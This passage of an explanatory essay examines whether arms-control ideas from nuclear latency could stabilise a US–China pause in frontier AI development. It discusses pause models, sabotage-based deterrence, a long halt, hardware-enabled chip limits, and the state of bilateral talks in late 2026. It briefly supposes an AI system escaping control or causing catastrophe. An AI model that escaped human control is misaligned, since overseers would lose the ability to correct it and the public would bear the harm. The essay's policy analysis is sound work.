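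An agreement could also limit the number of chips. If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, the follower's catch-up time in this model would start at somewhat more than 12 months and would not shrink. The Iran deal capped centrifuges as well as uranium for a similar reason. But a cap would also limit the services AI companies sell, and a follower that secretly improved its algorithms would still catch up sooner.

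These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and nobody knows whether the burden of real monitoring would be 13, 27 or 54 in the same units. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss. But the leader in the model restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the follower's temporary lead endangers the pause only if it is useful in itself.

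Gan also tried catastrophe risks closer to those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in disaster about 80 percent of the time. At first the leader would rather stay paused than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After six months of safety research the threat becomes believable, but the pause then holds only until month 10.4. The more durable finding is that growing computing power shortened the time to respond in every version where there was any to begin with.

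### Rivals who are equally strong

A clear leader has time to respond because the follower first has to catch up. If the follower had as many chips as the leader and did all its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring the follower would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at Gan's original price, but the pause could begin if the price were halved.

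If both countries also have equally good AI, either would take the lead on its first day of cheating. Stability then depends on how large a lead has to be before the other side can't recover.

| Lead that decides the contest | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It never starts |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Nobody knows which row is right, and two governments might disagree about it. The one that believed a short lead was decisive would be more tempted to cheat.

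Unequal prospects can also be a problem. If the leader expects to win 60 percent of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, because Gan assumes the same division would apply after a pause. The limit then falls from 18.9 months to 2.9 months. A leader with an advantage in time may therefore face a follower with less reason to sign, and Gan does not calculate the combined effect.

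### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state seeking to dominate others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and says it already describes the major powers' position.

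The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but sabotage would stop a project before it succeeded, rather than punish an attack as nuclear deterrence threatens to do. The closer precedents are Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria and the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants. One practical advantage of sabotage over Gan's pause is that a country that can stop its rival doesn't have to join a dangerous race in response.

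Governments would struggle to know when to strike an AI project, because they have no agreed sign that one is about to become dangerous. A stock of uranium at 60 percent enrichment can at least be measured. In the simplified model of preventive war, an easier attack is worth making on weaker suspicion, so easy sabotage would produce more attacks on projects that posed no threat. An attack could also miss its target. Iran's uranium was unaccounted for after the bombing, and copies of an AI model's weights are much easier to move than uranium. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could answer an air strike with nuclear weapons.

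To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. These measures would help, but they would require much of the negotiation that sabotage seemed to avoid. Sabotage looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing limits that both sides understand than as a replacement for those limits.

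### A long halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop AI development much earlier. Its draft treaty sets a low limit on training runs and restricts research into better algorithms, so it addresses both things that shorten AI breakout time. It also leaves a wide margin between permitted AI and dangerous AI.

But a halt might have to last for decades, until someone worked out how to build superhuman AI safely. One contributor to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 percent annually, and only a quarter of such agreements would last 20 years. The estimate is a judgement, and a strict halt could be more or less durable than a slowdown. Even so, anyone proposing a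 halt that must last several decades has to explain why it would hold up much better than the Iran deal, which the United States left after less than three years.

The same author also worries that researchers would spend the halt studying the wrong systems, since methods for controlling today's models may not work on later kinds of AI. The author estimates a 50 percent chance of a very good future after a ten-year slowdown enforced only by crude limits on computing power, compared with 95 percent under a well-run version of the project's own plan and 20 percent with no slowdown. The author helped write that plan and so could be expected to favor it. The institute's supporters could answer that studying more capable systems is itself risky.

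### A managed slowdown

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve gradually under inspection, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Companies build more data centres throughout, and the extra computing power lets them use safer but less efficient methods. More capable AI can also help with safety research.

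At the estimated rate of breakdown, an agreement running from 2029 to 2040 would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving intact. The author who reported that rate puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement at about 20 percent and thinks breakdown is the more neglected problem.

Davidson objects that the chips piled up during the slowdown would make a breakdown more dangerous. Under Gan's formulas, a stretch of progress that takes 18 months at the start of a pause would take six and a half months after two years, and about one month after five. The last figure is probably too extreme, because it assumes computing power would double every six months for five years, a thousandfold increase. But even after a two-year pause, governments would have much less time to notice a problem and stop than if they had never paused.

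Plan A accepts that the danger is real and proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. American companies would build their additional data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapsed, neither country could defend its distant sites, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Both would then rely on smaller stocks of chips, agreed on in advance.

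The 1946 plan also spread dangerous plants between countries, but its purpose was to let each government seize the plants on its soil and restore a balance if the agreement ended. Plan A instead needs the owners to destroy their data centres. By then the data centres might run much of the economy, and a government might hesitate for days over whether the agreement had ended. Persuading Congress to put American computing power within reach of the Chinese army would also be difficult.

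### Limits built into the chips

Another approach would build enforcement into the hardware. James Petrie and colleagues (2025) proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor beside each AI chip checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules, and a casing protects the processor from tampering. The rules might limit how many chips could work together on one training run. Governments could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

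If this worked, it would reduce the need for inspectors inside data centres, and Gan's example shows how valuable cheaper monitoring could be. It might also let a country prove it was following the rules without revealing its models, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described.

The millions of AI chips already in use don't have this equipment, so governments would have to retrofit them, collect them or wait for them to wear out. A state could also spend years trying in private to defeat the protection on chips it owned. China would be unlikely to trust an American lock on its computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence while it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,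 Bessent says* (2026). The two countries would have to design the lock together or check each other's designs.

### Whether arms control suits a general-purpose technology

Some scholars doubt that any version of arms control would work for AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue that agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is used throughout the economy and armed forces. Inspectors then need so much access that they also learn many other secrets. AI has both features. Nuclear technology is easier to control on both counts, because there are few enrichment plants and most of the economy doesn't use them.

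Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect knowledge of how to build capable AI to spread despite any controls, and think that restricting it to a few organisations would create new points of failure. They favour building resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

Resilience is worth having whether or not governments agree on limits, but it helps less against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to recover, or an attack that succeeds before the defences are ready. The argument about general-purpose technology is stronger against a treaty on AI as a whole than against limits on the largest training runs, which only a few organisations can carry out. The Iran deal similarly limited enrichment without banning nuclear power. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips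 a dangerous run needs, so a narrow agreement would have to become broader over time.

### How AI differs from nuclear latency

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress near the end | Enriched uranium does not speed up centrifuges | Better models speed up work on the next ones | Hurts |
| Copying | A state has to make or steal every kilogram | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Mostly hurts |
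| Who does the work | Mostly governments and regulated utilities | Mostly private companies | Mixed |
| Number of actors | About 30 states have had the plants | Two countries lead | Helps now, less so later |
| Supply of equipment | Many countries can build centrifuges | One company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines | Helps while it lasts |
| Danger to whoever breaks out | Mainly attack by rivals | The AI itself may cause a catastrophe | Helps if governments believe it |

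The most harmful difference is probably that AI progress accelerates itself. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half three. Gan's 18.9-month limit applies to a pause at the beginning of this period. Plan A would pause near the end, when the same chips would do research about ten times as fast, so its margin could be smaller.

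Copying has a more complicated effect. Someone who stole the leader's weights could close the gap overnight, but Gan assumes gradual borrowing and leaves this out. A follower that depends on borrowing also slows down when the leader stops, which is why Gan gives the leader 12 months instead of six. Halving the rate of borrowing would give the leader almost three more months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add only about one.

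But tighter secrecy makes inspection harder. The same Plan A author estimates that publishing nearly all research would let secret projects use 38 percent of the progress made under the agreement, while giving the outside world about 90 percent of the information relevant to safety. Strict secrecy would reduce the first figure to 7 percent but give outsiders almost none of that information. These numbers are guesses. Nuclear inspectors rarely face such a sharp tradeoff, because they can weigh a cylinder of uranium without learning how to enrich it.

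Private companies make intentions even harder to judge. A government normally has to decide to build a bomb, whereas a company could cross an AI limit while trying to win customers, without its government knowing. But companies also have competitors and employees who may report what they see.

Rules for one country's companies can also backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. Gan tested a cap on monthly risk that would make the leader's own AI safer. The cap raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent because it slowed the leader at the most dangerous stage and let a less careful follower catch up. Fixing the shares of computing power for research and safety from the start lowered the chance to 41 percent. National regulation could therefore help or hurt an eventual agreement, depending on when it slows companies down.

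The small number of leading actors is an advantage, since two countries have only one relationship to manage, but it may not last. The number of latent nuclear states has hardly changed in 50 years, while the number of groups that can reach a given level of AI capability rises as algorithms improve and companies release open-weight models. A pact between the United States and China would need a way to bring in other countries before they caught up.

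Chip manufacturing offers a control point that nuclear inspectors never had. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, but no country can yet make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. How long that remains true depends largely on China. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, though he was defending American export controls at the time. Those controls give the leader in Gan's account more time to respond by widening its lead, but they also give China a reason to build a separate supply chain that outsiders would find harder to monitor.

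The last row of the table could matter most, because a change of belief could make a government afraid of its own AI but not of its own atomic bomb. In Gan's example, a government that cheats alone accepts a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and inspectors would have to catch 32 percent of attempts to deter it. If it believed the chance was only 15 percent, they would have to catch 39 percent. If it believed the chance was 34 percent, cheating would be worth no more than cooperating, so the government would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

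Fear of AI can weaken deterrence too, as it did when Gan used the scenario's higher risks. A government that thinks racing is suicidal may not restart when its rival cheats, and a rival that knows this is less deterred from cheating. Latency is probably safest when both governments are afraid to break out alone and each can respond to cheating without racing, for example by cutting off chips or sabotaging the project. A reckless government facing a frightened one would be much more dangerous.

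### Where US–China talks stood in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed to limit AI development. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

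In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

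Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. Such an agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war but would not limit what either country builds. At the same summit Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

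The incident channel could help if an AI system escaped control or attacked foreign computers, since a quick explanation might prevent the victim from blaming the other government. It would do little to catch a secret project, because it relies on each country to report its own problems. Sharing test methods might be more useful in the long run, because governments would need something similar before they could agree on which AI systems were too dangerous to build.

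Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test the improvement in relations. Bessent maintained that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as their main unfinished business.
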